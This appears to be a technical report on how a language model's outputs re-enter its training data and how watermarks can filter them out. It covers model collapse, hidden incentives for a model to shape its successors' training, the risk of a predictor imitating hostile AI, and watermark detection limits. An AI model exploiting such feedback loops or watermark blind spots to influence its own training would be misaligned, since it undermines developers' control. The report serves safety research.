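# Keeping a language model's own outputs out of its later training data

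## How a model's outputs return to its training data

Some time after releasing a language model, developers train it further, or train a successor, on newer text, called the retraining corpus. By the time they assemble this corpus, people have used the released model for months or years, and some of its output has reached websites, documents and the developers' own records. The retraining corpus therefore includes some of the model's own output.

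A model's "own outputs" are texts written by the same model that is due for another round of training. Developers can look for these texts and remove them in four ways: check for a watermark (a statistical pattern in the model's word choices), consult a record of where a text came from, search stored past outputs, or use a classifier that judges from the wording alone whether a machine wrote a text. Text from other companies' models raises related problems and looks much like the model's own on a web page.

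### Three routes back

Suppose a gardener asks a deployed model why her roses have black spots on their leaves, and posts the answer on her blog. A few weeks later a crawler, a program that collects web pages, copies the post into an archive. A developer downloads the archive, strips out menus and duplicate pages, and trains on the rest. The post carries her name, and nothing on the page shows that a model wrote it.

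The provider's conversation log has held the same answer since the model produced it. If its terms of service allow, the provider can select logged conversations for further training. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) predicts that records of genuine human interactions with models will become more valuable as generated text fills the web, which gives providers a reason to use their logs. But the log of the rose conversation consists mostly of the model's 300 words, although it does record who wrote each turn.

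The gardener also copies two paragraphs of the answer into a newsletter, changes a few phrases and adds some sentences of her own. The next day she pastes the newsletter into a new conversation and asks for a shorter version. The model's words now appear in the log as user text, so a provider that trained only on user text would still train on them. A commenter on the forum post *Watermarking considered overrated?* describes systems that do this automatically, feeding outputs from one customer account into the prompts of another. A model that searches the web before answering may also fetch the gardener's blog post, a situation that *RAG Collapse* (2026) examines.

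Public counts exist only for the web. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots by Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose web archive AI developers often use. About 10% of the pages from July 2026 showed strong signs of AI authorship, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Pew found such signs in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. By domain, the signs appeared on about 10% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages, and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

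Other estimates are higher. The firm Graphite sampled 55,400 articles and lists, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports its finding that AI wrote most of the text in about half of new articles, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. Search Engine Journal attributes most of the gap between Graphite's and Pew's estimates to their different samples, since Pew also scored forums, homepages and category pages, where people seldom use AI. All these estimates rely at least partly on Pangram, a commercial detector, so they could share its errors.

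None of the counts separates one model's text from another's. If a single model had written a fifth of the AI text on the web, its outputs would make up about 2% of a corpus resembling Pew's July sample. The share would be closer to 7% in a corpus of pages published since ChatGPT's release, and a developer who retrains mainly to bring a model up to date wants recent pages.

### What the copies do together

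All deployed copies of a model run on the same weights, the numbers learned in training, so they follow the same policy, which is the rule that gives the probability of each output in each situation. A habit of the policy therefore appears wherever a situation triggers it. This repetition matters because one conversation in a billion changes nothing that a later model could learn.

Suppose a model wrote one billion of the ten billion documents in a corpus, and a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 human documents and one of every 100 model documents. Then nine million human documents and ten million model documents contain the phrase. The total is 19 million, compared with ten million if humans had written the whole corpus. Removing one conversation lowers the total by at most one. In general, if the model's share of the corpus is *s*, and the phrase has frequency *h* in human text and *m*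 in the model's text, its frequency in the corpus moves from *h* to *h* + *s*(*m* − *h*). This report calls that shift collective influence. It is proportional to *s*, the share that all copies of the model contribute together.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures than to answers to the same problem that did not. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as all other use. The habit spread beyond that personality during training, when mentions without the Nerdy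 instruction grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

A feedback loop partly explains the model's frequent use of the word "goblin". Developers collected answers that the model had generated during training and reused them as examples in a later stage of training, which reinforced the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI resorted to an instruction in its coding product to suppress mentions of the creatures.

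The goblin habit returned through model-written text that OpenAI had chosen to train on. Developers often train on such text deliberately, calling it synthetic data, because they can produce it in quantity and choose its content. They also know where it came from. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it could filter creature words out of its training data. The following sections discuss how to exclude text that returns unplanned and unlabeled. The goblin case still shows that a small habit of one policy can persist and grow when its outputs are used as training data.

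### Quality

The better-known reason to exclude a model's own outputs is that they may make the next model worse. Shumailov and colleagues named this effect model collapse. When each generation of models trains on text from the generation before, rare content disappears early, and later the output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original human text.

*RAG Collapse* illustrates the mechanism with a die. If a fair die is rolled ten times and a new die is weighted to match the results, there is about a 16% chance that no 2 comes up. In that case the new die can never show a 2, and neither can any die built from its rolls. A language model resembles a die with an enormous number of faces, most of them rare. In a sample of *M* texts, anything with a probability below 1/*M* appears less than once on average. Further error arises if the model is too small to represent the text faithfully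 or if training fails to find the best fit.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation for every passage, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated the cycle. Performance fell, and by the ninth generation the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

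They generated the text with beam search, which made the decline look steeper because it looks for the most probable continuation and so discards rare wording at once. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) ran a similar loop with several ways of choosing tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen human text better. After nine rounds of beam search, the perplexity of SmolLM2, a small open model, had risen from 13.4 to 88.9. When tokens were drawn directly from the model's probabilities, it reached only 14.8. The perplexity of GPT-2, an older model, doubled even with direct sampling.

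A more basic objection is that in the experiments that produced collapse, each generation's text replaced the text before it, whereas real corpora grow and keep the human text of earlier years. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two arrangements using models of 9 to 125 million parameters trained on short children's stories. The error on test stories rose with every round when new text replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when new text was added to the old. Dataset growth alone did not explain the difference, because models trained on fully synthetic datasets of the same growing size still got worse, though more slowly.

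They also proved the result for linear models. If each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the error added by round *i* shrinks as 1/*i*², because the new data are a smaller share of the total each time. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error is bounded however many rounds follow.

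The "real" stories in the language experiment were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which makes them an odd substitute for human writing. With image models, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result called *strong model collapse*, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. However, *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) reports that in the simple die-like model, the expected number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the sample size times the entropy (the spread) of the starting distribution. For a corpus of trillions of tokens, total collapse would take far longer than any practical timescale, although rare content would disappear much sooner.

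If a developer keeps the human text it already has, failing to filter out some of the model's own outputs slightly reduces diversity. Quality is therefore a reason to filter, but not to filter perfectly.

### Influence

The other reason to exclude model-written pages applies even if every page is excellent. A system whose outputs affect its later training may come to favour outputs that influence that training, even if its developers trained it to optimise only for the current conversation. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, worked out how this could happen.

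"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" opens with the example of a news recommender that developers grade on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience, either driving off readers whose clicks are hard to guess or narrowing the interests of those who stay. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. An incentive to cause such a shift is present whenever the shift would raise the learner's score. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Grading a learner only on its immediate performance usually hides the incentive without removing it, and a change to the training procedure can reveal it.

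They built two very small tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops being random on the next turn and is trivial to predict. The learner accepts slightly more error now in exchange for an easier task later. The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more on the current turn but loses a full point on the next. A learner that counts only the current reward should therefore defect, even though always defecting averages −1/2 a turn and always cooperating averages 0.

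Ordinary training methods passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. The learners' goal did not change, and they still trained only on the current turn. But with large populations they often failed the tests, because learners that happened to make future turns easier scored better and were copied.

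Selection over longer periods does not explain every failure, because Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, sometimes failed even with no outer loop. In three of five runs, the learner continued to cooperate 80–90% of the time. This happened because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous turn, which created good conditions for the current one. Its estimate of the current action's value therefore includes the benefit of the previous action.

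This work did not involve training a language model, so applying its findings to language models is an inference, though a somewhat plausible one. Language model developers also have an outer loop, in which they train candidate models, keep those that score well, and build the next generation from them. If earlier versions wrote part of the text used to train and test the candidates, a policy gains an advantage by leaving behind text that its successors can predict easily. The correlation also has a counterpart, since the policy being trained wrote part of the corpus.

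The same experiments leave the size of the effect in practice uncertain. Failures became more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between selections, whereas a developer compares few large models and takes months over each. However, in a simulated news recommender, the outer loop increased the shift in the audience only among learners with an accuracy above 60%, so weaker learners are a poor guide to stronger ones. Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners among separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier actions. It reduced failures in the small tests to nearly the level of ordinary training but did not work well in the recommender. Filtering a model's own outputs out of the corpus is a direct attempt to cut the same link between what a policy writes and what later trains it.

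### Hubinger's case for filtering

*Watermarking considered overrated?* argues that the drawbacks of watermarks outweigh their benefits. In most cases readers want to know whether the supposed author stands behind a text, which a digital signature can show. Watermarks would catch some students who cheat. But anyone with enough access to a model's internals can get around a watermark, so a provider that relied on one would have to deny that access to outside researchers, some of whose research is useful for safety.

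Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the post had overlooked a benefit of watermarks, which let developers filter AI text out of the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. He was concerned less about quality than about a danger that *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) had described earlier. The paper treats a language model as a predictor of whatever text its developers' collection procedure would pick up. While people write nearly all of that text, asking for a good research paper yields a prediction of what a good researcher would write. Once AI systems write much of it, the same request may yield a prediction of what an AI system would write, and that system might be deceptive or hostile even if the predictor has no bad aims of its own.

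Two things make a model more likely to predict that a page was written by an AI. First, more AI text in the corpus raises the starting probability that any given page comes from an AI. Second, as AI systems improve, outstanding quality becomes evidence that an AI wrote the page. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, which would probably have been played by a very good human in 1990 and by a computer in 2022. The two effects multiply. Suppose AI systems write 1% of pages and are ten times as likely as people to produce a page of some high standard. A page of that standard has about a 9% chance of being AI-written. If AI systems write 10% of pages, the chance is about 53%.

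If a model infers that it is predicting its own text, whatever it writes next counts as a correct prediction. A related risk is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a predictor that accounts for the effects of its predictions may settle on ones that make themselves come true. For example, a forecast of falling share prices can set off the sales that lower them. Hubinger and colleagues note that text from a model's close predecessor can introduce something like this self-reference into the training data. Their concern is close to that of Krueger and colleagues, but it starts from what a model infers rather than how developers select models.

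They are themselves guarded about removing AI-written text from the corpus. The hope is that a model that reads a great deal about AI systems, but nothing written by one, will learn never to predict AI text. They raise three objections. First, if any AI text slips through, "never predict AI text" no longer fits the data. Second, nobody knows how to control what a model concludes about how its data were collected. Third, and perhaps most serious in their view, a highly capable hostile system could get people to write what it wants.

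The objection about leaks requires much stricter filtering than the other arguments for exclusion do. The collective influence of a model's own outputs falls in proportion to the share that remains in the training data, so a filter that removes nine tenths of them also removes nine tenths of that influence. But if the aim is that a model should never learn to predict AI text, even a very good filter may not be enough. It would also have to catch text by every other model, which a provider cannot find by searching its own records.

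### Counting what a filter catches

Three figures describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of the model's own outputs in the corpus that the filter catches. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written text that it wrongly flags. The residual share is the share of the corpus that is still the model's own text after filtering. The table shows an invented corpus of one million documents, all written by either people or the model.

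| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Own outputs | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Human-written documents | 9,000 | 891,000 | 900,000 |
| Whole corpus | 99,000 | 901,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter removes 90,000 of the 100,000 model-written documents, a recall of 90%. It also removes 9,000 of the 900,000 documents that people wrote, a false-positive rate of 1%, and these make up one in eleven of all the documents removed. The residual share of model-written documents is 10,000 out of 901,000, about 1.1%, down from 10% before filtering. Recall alone is a poor measure of a filter, because one that flagged every document would score 100% and leave the developer with nothing to train on.

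## How a text watermark is embedded and detected

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, a score called a logit. Software then uses a standard formula to turn the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. A watermark is applied after the model has computed the logits, so a provider can add one to a finished model without retraining it. Google's developer documentation describes its SynthID Text watermark as a logits processor, a step that adjusts the logits before the draw.

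Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares watermarking to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi and has a list of the moves can tell that they came from pi.

To embed a text watermark, the software combines a secret key with the last few tokens at each position and passes them through a hash function. The function returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input, and that number influences which token comes next. Including the preceding tokens makes the favoured words change constantly. If the software used the key alone, it would favour the same words at every position, and readers would soon notice.

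A detector uses the key and the preceding tokens to recompute which tokens the watermark favoured at each position, then tests whether the text contains them more often than expected by chance. It doesn't need the model or the prompt. This is a large practical advantage for a corpus filter, because hashing trillions of tokens takes far less computation than running a language model over them.

### Green lists

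*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) uses the hash to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. In the simplest version, the previous token determines which half of the vocabulary is green, and the model may write only green tokens. Someone who writes without knowing the lists picks a green token about half the time, so the chance that 16 tokens in a row are all green is about 1 in 65,536. But the rule damages the text. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", and if "Obama" is on the red list, the model has to write something else.

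The practical version of the watermark leaves red tokens available and adds a bonus, δ, to the logit of every green token. This multiplies each green token's weight by e^δ, and the software then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the green tokens had a total probability of *G* before the bonus, a green token's probability goes from *p* to *p*e^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)*G*), and a red token's goes from *p* to *p* / (1 + (e^δ − 1)*G*).

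A model completing the sentence "The weather today was cold and…" might give "overcast" and "grey" a probability of 50% each. If δ is 2, the watermark multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4. With "overcast" green and "grey" red, their probabilities become 88% and 12%. The next time the model chooses between these words, a different word will probably come before them, so "grey" may be green and "overcast" red.

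To test a text, the detector rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

where *g* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the length of the text and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of the chance variation in that number.

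Suppose a text has 200 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green. Text written without the key would contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or 6.1. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector should flag texts with about 65 green tokens or more. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a stricter threshold of *z* = 4, or about 75 green tokens. Unmarked text reaches that threshold roughly 3 times in 100,000. If the model had a wide choice of equally likely words at every position, a bonus of 2 would raise the green share of marked text from 25% to 71%, or about 142 tokens, for a *z* of 15.

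The formula assumes that each token is an independent trial, but repetition can break this assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written biography gains a green token each time it gives the full name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest that the detector count each pair of tokens only once.

### Choosing a threshold for a corpus

A threshold of *z* = 4 makes sense where a false positive could lead a teacher to accuse a student of cheating. When a developer filters a retraining corpus, a false positive removes only one document among millions, so a much lower threshold is reasonable.

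The gain can be large when the mark is weak. Suppose that every document in the earlier invented corpus (900,000 by humans and 100,000 by the model) is 200 tokens long, and that only 36% of the tokens in the model's documents are green, perhaps because their subjects left the model little choice of words. The table compares three thresholds.

| Green tokens needed | False-positive rate | Human documents discarded | Own outputs caught | Residual share |
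|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 75 (*z* = 4) | below 0.01% | under 100 | 35,000 | 6.7% |
| 65 | about 1% | 9,000 | 87,000 | 1.4% |
| 61 | about 5% | 45,000 | 96,000 | 0.5% |

The strict threshold keeps nearly every human document but leaves about two thirds of the model's text in the corpus. Allowing a 1% false-positive rate cuts the model's remaining share, and with it the model's collective influence, to about a fifth of what the strict threshold leaves. Raising the rate to 5% removes another 9,000 of the model's documents but also another 36,000 human ones, which may still be worthwhile if human text is plentiful.

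The human documents lost this way are close to a random sample, because the green lists don't depend on subject or style. Boilerplate is an exception, because a fixed key always gives the same passage the same score. If a standard licence notice happens to score highly, the filter will flag every page where the notice makes up most of the text.

Documents that mix human and generated text complicate the choice. Three marked paragraphs in a long human-written essay may not lift the whole essay's score above the threshold. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's watermark, describes a search for such passages that tests windows of several lengths, each overlapping the next by half. If the shortest window is 50 tokens, a 2,000-token document yields about 160 windows. Any of them could raise a false alarm, so keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% per document requires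 a rate of about 1 in 16,000 per window. The developer loses much of the freedom to use a loose threshold, but can cut out the marked passage and keep the rest of the essay.

### Keyed sampling

The green bonus changes what the model writes even on average. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, half the vocabulary is green, and δ is 2. The two words can fall on the lists in four equally likely ways. Across these four cases, the average probability of "overcast" is 57%.

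In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method that avoids this. For every candidate token, the hash of the key and the preceding tokens gives a number *R* between 0 and 1. The software picks the token with the largest value of *R*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the token's probability. If "overcast" gets an *R* of 0.5 and "grey" gets 0.7, the values are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.32 and 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41, so the software picks "grey". If the two *R* values were swapped, it would pick "overcast".

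Sander and colleagues explain the rule as a race in which each token runs a distance of −ln *R* at a speed equal to its probability, and the first to finish is chosen. Because the distances follow an exponential distribution, a token with a 60% probability has exactly a 60% chance of winning. Researchers call the method Gumbel sampling because it is equivalent to adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and picking the token with the largest total.

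The winning token tends to have a high *R*, so the detector recomputes *R* for each token in a text and adds up the scores −ln(1 − *R*). In unmarked text these scores average 1. For 200 tokens, their total averages 200 with a standard deviation of about 14, and it exceeds 234 about 1% of the time. In marked text the average score depends on how many options the model had. With *n* equally likely candidates it is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which gives 1.5 for two candidates and 2.9 for ten. If the model had an even choice between two words at all 200 positions, the total would be about 300, far above 234. If it had such a choice at only one position in ten and no choice elsewhere, the total would be about 210, which unmarked text often exceeds.

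Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, list removing synthetic text from future models' training data as one use of a watermark. They call a method distortion-free if every token keeps its original probability when averaged over the random numbers. Aaronson's method doesn't meet this standard when contexts repeat, because with a fixed key the same preceding tokens always produce the same values of *R*, so some phrases come up too often. The effect was easy to see in their experiments when they asked for a list of 20 movies. For a retraining corpus, this is a small drawback of watermarking itself. If all deployed copies use one key, they share the key's biases as well as the policy's, and models trained on their text may learn those biases.

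Their alternative doesn't use a hash. The provider and the detector share a long list of random numbers, and each response starts from a random place in it. The detector slides blocks of a text along the list and looks for the best match, allowing for inserted and deleted words. It then repeats the search with freshly generated lists to see how good a match would occur by chance. Reaching a significance level of 1% takes at least 99 of these repeats. The computation for each search grows with the product of the text length, the list length and the square of the block length. That is manageable for one suspicious essay but demanding for a web archive, where a hash-based detector needs only a single pass.

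### Tournament sampling

Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, call it the first production-ready watermark for language models. SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In each round, the key and the preceding tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances, ties are broken at random, and the overall winner becomes the next token in the text.

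Suppose the candidates are "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "windy". In the first round "overcast" scores 0 and the other two words score 1, so "grey" and "windy" go through. In the second round "grey" scores 1 and "windy" scores 0, and the model writes "grey".

Each extra round doubles the number of candidates, so 30 rounds would take over a billion. The software can calculate the outcome without drawing any of them. Let *G* be the total probability of the words that score 1 in a round. In each round, the software raises the probability of a word that scores 1 from *p* to *p*(2 − *G*) and lowers that of a word that scores 0 from *p* to *p*(1 − *G*). After the last round, it draws one word using the adjusted probabilities.

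On average, each word still keeps its original probability. In the earlier example, "overcast" has a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. If only "overcast" scores 1, its probability rises to 84%. If only "grey" scores 1, the probability of "overcast" falls to 36%. If both score 1 or both score 0, it stays at 60%. These four cases are equally likely, so the average probability of "overcast" is 60%.

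To test a text, the detector looks up the scores of its words. These average 0.5 in unmarked text, whereas the winner of the one-round tournament just described scores 1 about 62% of the time. The simplest test averages the scores over all tokens and rounds. But each round leaves less freedom in the choice of word, so later rounds carry less signal and dilute the average. Omidi and colleagues also discuss a Bayesian score, which estimates the probability that the text is marked and can give less weight to the weaker rounds.

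The same run of preceding tokens can occur more than once in a response. SynthID-Text applies the key only the first time and samples normally after that, so it doesn't keep favouring the same continuation.

Google DeepMind tested the watermark's effect on quality by serving a watermarked model to part of Gemini's traffic. Across about 20 million responses, there was no statistically significant difference between the watermarked and unmarked models in the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic, whose own watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, reports that human raters in a separate controlled study saw no difference in quality when they compared marked and unmarked answers side by side. These results are good evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably harm single answers, but weaker evidence about variety, because a user who rates one answer can't tell whether thousands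 of other users received something similar.

### Why predictable text carries little signal

Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate text that is hard to mark with a well-known sentence and a short loop that adds up a list of numbers, much like these two lines:

```
The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog
for (k=0; k<len; k++) total+=prices[k]
```

After the first few tokens, a person and a model would finish either line in the same way. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 99.9% after "lazy". Even if "dog" is red and every alternative is green, a bonus of 2 lowers its probability only to 99.3%. Gumbel sampling picks "dog" almost regardless of its *R*, so its *R* is no higher than in unmarked text. In a tournament, nearly every candidate is "dog". Because the word appears whatever the key is, it provides almost no evidence that anyone used the key.

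Entropy measures how much freedom the model has in choosing the next token. It is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all candidate tokens, measured in nats. An even choice between two words has 0.69 nats. If "dog" has only one alternative after "lazy", that choice has about 0.008 nats, so it would take almost 90 such tokens to match the entropy of one even choice.

Entropy also limits what any detector can achieve. Sander and colleagues prove that a distortion-free watermark cannot provide more evidence per token than the entropy it removes, which is the part of the randomness in the model's choices that the key now determines. Combined with a standard inequality from information theory, this sets a minimum text length. A detector can catch 90% of marked texts with a false-positive rate of 1% only if the key removes at least 3.8 nats in total, about as much entropy as six even choices between two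 words. At the stricter threshold of *z* = 4, the minimum is about 9 nats, or thirteen such choices, and actual schemes need more than these minimums. A looser threshold thus helps most with short or predictable texts, which have little entropy.

For green lists, Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a related measure, spike entropy, to prove a lower bound on the expected number of green tokens. The spike entropy of a set of probabilities is the sum of *p* / (1 + *cp*), where *c* is a constant that depends on δ and γ. It is smallest when one token has all the probability and largest when the probability is evenly spread. The bound is a fixed multiple of the text's length *T* times its average spike entropy. If one token always has all the probability, the bound equals γ*T*, the number expected by chance.

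They checked the result on about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, which a small open model wrote from prompts taken from news-like web text. Half the vocabulary was green and δ was 2. The formula predicted an average of at least 142 green tokens per passage, and the actual average was 159.5. At *z* = 4 the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. All the ones it missed were in the quarter with the lowest spike entropy, where the text was most predictable. Typically, the model had reproduced human text from memory. These misses matter less for a retraining corpus than the detection rate suggests, because a memorised passage contains few of the model's own habits.

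Chat models are harder to watermark than models that simply continue a text, because training them to follow instructions makes their answers more predictable. Kuditipudi and colleagues detected their watermark in only about 25% of responses from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, at a significance level of 1%. The median response was about 100 tokens long. They could detect the watermark reliably from 35 tokens in text from the models without instruction training.

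A detector can make better use of the few free choices in a predictable text. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) shows that when entropy is low, detection depends on the tail of the distribution from which a watermark draws its random scores. A heavy-tailed distribution occasionally produces very large scores, so a few free choices can stand out among many forced ones. Sander and colleagues instead have a second language model estimate the entropy at each position, so that the detector can give forced tokens as little as a tenth of the normal weight. In their tests, this raised the detection rate for 200-token answers by 4 to 23 percentage points. However, it requires running a language model over the whole corpus, which removes a watermark's main computational advantage. A developer might reserve this method for documents that score just below the detection threshold.

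### textGrain

Gumbel sampling is deterministic once the key and the preceding tokens are fixed, so two users who ask the same question in the same words tend to get the same answer. OpenAI's textGrain, announced in October 2026, limits how much the key controls the choice of each token. Its technical report, by Xiang Li and colleagues, defines an entropy budget, β, as the largest fraction of each token's entropy that the key may remove, with fresh random numbers determining the rest.

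Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) describe the method mathematically in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. The software first uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into groups. It also uses them to generate a table of random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, with one row for each group and several columns. It then spreads each group's probability across the columns so that every column has the same total and as much probability as possible falls in cells with high numbers. This is a problem in optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that deals with distributing given supplies over given destinations at the best total value.

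Suppose there are two groups with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the random numbers favour group A in column 1 and group B in column 2. One possible distribution is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Group B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The key then selects one of the two columns with equal probability. Group A makes up 0.4 of column 1's total of 0.5, so its probability there is 80%. In column 2 its probability is 40%, so the average is still 60%. The software draws a group using the selected column's probabilities, then draws a token from that group in the model's original proportions. Each draw uses fresh random numbers.

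The budget limits how far the table can depart from an even split. With β = 0, each group would be spread evenly over the columns, and the key would have no effect. If each group contains a single token, the distribution above removes about 13% of the choice's entropy. The most extreme distribution would put 0.5 of group A in column 1 and all of group B in column 2, which would remove about 63%.

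To test a text, the detector rebuilds the groups, the table and the choice of column from the key. For each token, it looks up the number in the cell for that token's group and the selected column. It converts the number into a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores as for Gumbel sampling. The detector doesn't use the model's probabilities or the budget, so it again needs only the text and the key.

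textGrain gives up some signal in return for variety. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee analysed detection when the model gives one token at each position a probability of 1 − Δ, where Δ is small. As a text of *n* tokens gets longer, Gumbel sampling remains detectable as long as Δ shrinks more slowly than 1/*n*. With a fixed number of columns, textGrain requires Δ to shrink more slowly than 1/√*n*. Ignoring constants, the thresholds for a text of 10,000 tokens are a Δ of about 1 in 10,000 for Gumbel sampling and 1 in 100 for textGrain. The analysis applies to very long texts and doesn't give detection rates for ordinary answers, but it suggests that textGrain will do worse on highly predictable text such as code.

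A watermark can keep some randomness without this loss. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee constructed a simple distortion-free scheme that removes the same amount of entropy as textGrain and remains detectable in a case where textGrain does not. They attribute the loss to the limited number of columns in textGrain's table. Adding columns helps up to a point, but the software must then fill and solve a larger table for every token.

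OpenAI says the watermark does not affect the quality of answers or the performance of its models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI маркуватиме згенерований текст водяними знаками через вимоги ЄС* from Finance.ua. The report gives no figures for this. OpenAI also claims that textGrain outperforms SynthID on text, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*.

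Sander and colleagues published a more detailed comparison. They work for Meta, which has a competing watermark. Because OpenAI's code is not public, they had to write their own version of textGrain. One of their tests compares how improbable the chosen words were with how improbable they should have been under the model's own probabilities. A watermark that pushed the model towards odd words would make the chosen words more improbable than expected. They found no such difference for textGrain or the other watermarks they tested. This supports OpenAI's claim about quality with respect to word choice.

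They measured variety by generating many answers to the same question under one key and calculating how much wording the answers shared. They then compared how often each detector succeeded at the same level of variety. On 200-token answers from the open model Qwen3.5-9B, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detectors for textGrain and SynthID-Text both succeeded 89% of the time, and the detector for Meta's TextSeal2 succeeded 91% of the time. These differences are within the margin of error, so textGrain had no advantage over SynthID-Text in this setting.

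The results changed under speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The watermark can weaken when the large model replaces a rejected draft. With OpenAI's own procedure for making these replacements, textGrain reached 84%, compared with 50% for SynthID-Text, but the large model accepted fewer drafts and produced 5% fewer tokens per round. With a procedure that kept the full speed, textGrain fell to 67%.

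## Which text a watermark filter would miss

A watermark filter misses some of a model's own outputs because they were never watermarked or because their watermark is too weak to detect. A looser threshold catches some of the weakly marked text but also removes more human-written documents. It doesn't help with unmarked text, which scores no higher than human writing.

### What EU law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI began marking text to comply with Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable where technically feasible, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live* (2026). The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.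 Nobody has to label content produced before that date, according to Hamit's *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (2026).

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026, with one section for companies that provide AI systems and another for those that use them (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply with Article 50, while other companies must show that their own approach does, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026).

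The code doesn't require a watermark in free-form text of fewer than 200 tokens (about 150 words), as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) points out. Many forum comments and product reviews are shorter than that, so a provider could follow the code and still leave many of its model's texts unmarked.

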